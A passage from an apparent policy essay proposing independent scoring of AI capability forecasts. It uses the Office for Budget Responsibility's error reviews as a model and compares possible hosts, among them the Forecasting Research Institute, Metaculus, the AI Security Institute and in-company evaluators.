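In the sample forecast, for example, the outcome of 37 hours was 16% above the median forecast of 32. The developer had expected to triple its computing power but increased it fivefold. When the investigators put the true figure into the developer's formula, it gave 44 hours, and the outcome was 16% below that. The developer had underestimated how much computing power it would have and overestimated how much a given increase would help. As with the budget forecast of July 2020, the two errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen next time.

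The Office for Budget Responsibility separates errors caused by shocks, by later changes in policy and by its own methods. Its forecasts of borrowing in 2024–25 were too low partly because the 2022 rise in energy prices pushed up wages and inflation for longer than expected. It has since changed its assumptions about how energy prices affect inflation. It also tests its critics' explanations, such as some economists' claim that it underestimates how much extra government spending raises growth in the short run. It compared its October 2024 forecast with growth in 2025 and decided that this was unlikely, but said it would check again when it had more years of data.

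However, the forecasters themselves decide which errors were unforeseeable, so they can easily excuse their mistakes by blaming "shocks". For AI, outsiders should do this study, using assumptions that the forecasters wrote down in advance.

### Who could run it

The Forecasting Research Institute is the closest to being ready to host the scoring, because it already has the questions, the panel, the archive and experience making difficult rulings. But it would be scoring its own panel with its own questions, and it depends on grants from funders with views about AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy. Metaculus has more questions and rules on them constantly, but it also employs the professional forecasters and enters its own AI systems in the tournaments it scores.

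A government institute would have more authority and could ask for information that companies won't publish. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat of the report, which over 100 independent experts write with advice from representatives of more than 30 countries. The institute therefore has useful experience of supporting a body it doesn't control. But governments also promote their AI industries, and a minister may not welcome a finding that official forecasts were wrong.

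Evaluators who work inside AI companies, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, can measure outcomes that other outsiders can't see. But they depend on the company to let them in and to let them publish their evidence, so they are badly placed to run the whole process.

The work would be better divided among three groups. Evaluators inside the companies would supply measurements, a research institute or platform would write the questions, and a small separate body would keep the register, appoint the judges and publish the report. No AI company should pay for that body directly. Grants of five years or more would make it harder for a funder to punish an unwelcome result, but a legal duty to report would be a stronger protection. The British government pays for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which still had to report that its borrowing forecast from March 2024 was £65 billion too low.

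A law could take years, but existing organizations could run a cheaper version. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus could judge the outcomes of each other's AI forecasting questions and publish any disagreements. The EU's AI Office could keep every estimate it receives and, after two years, publish their average error without naming the companies.
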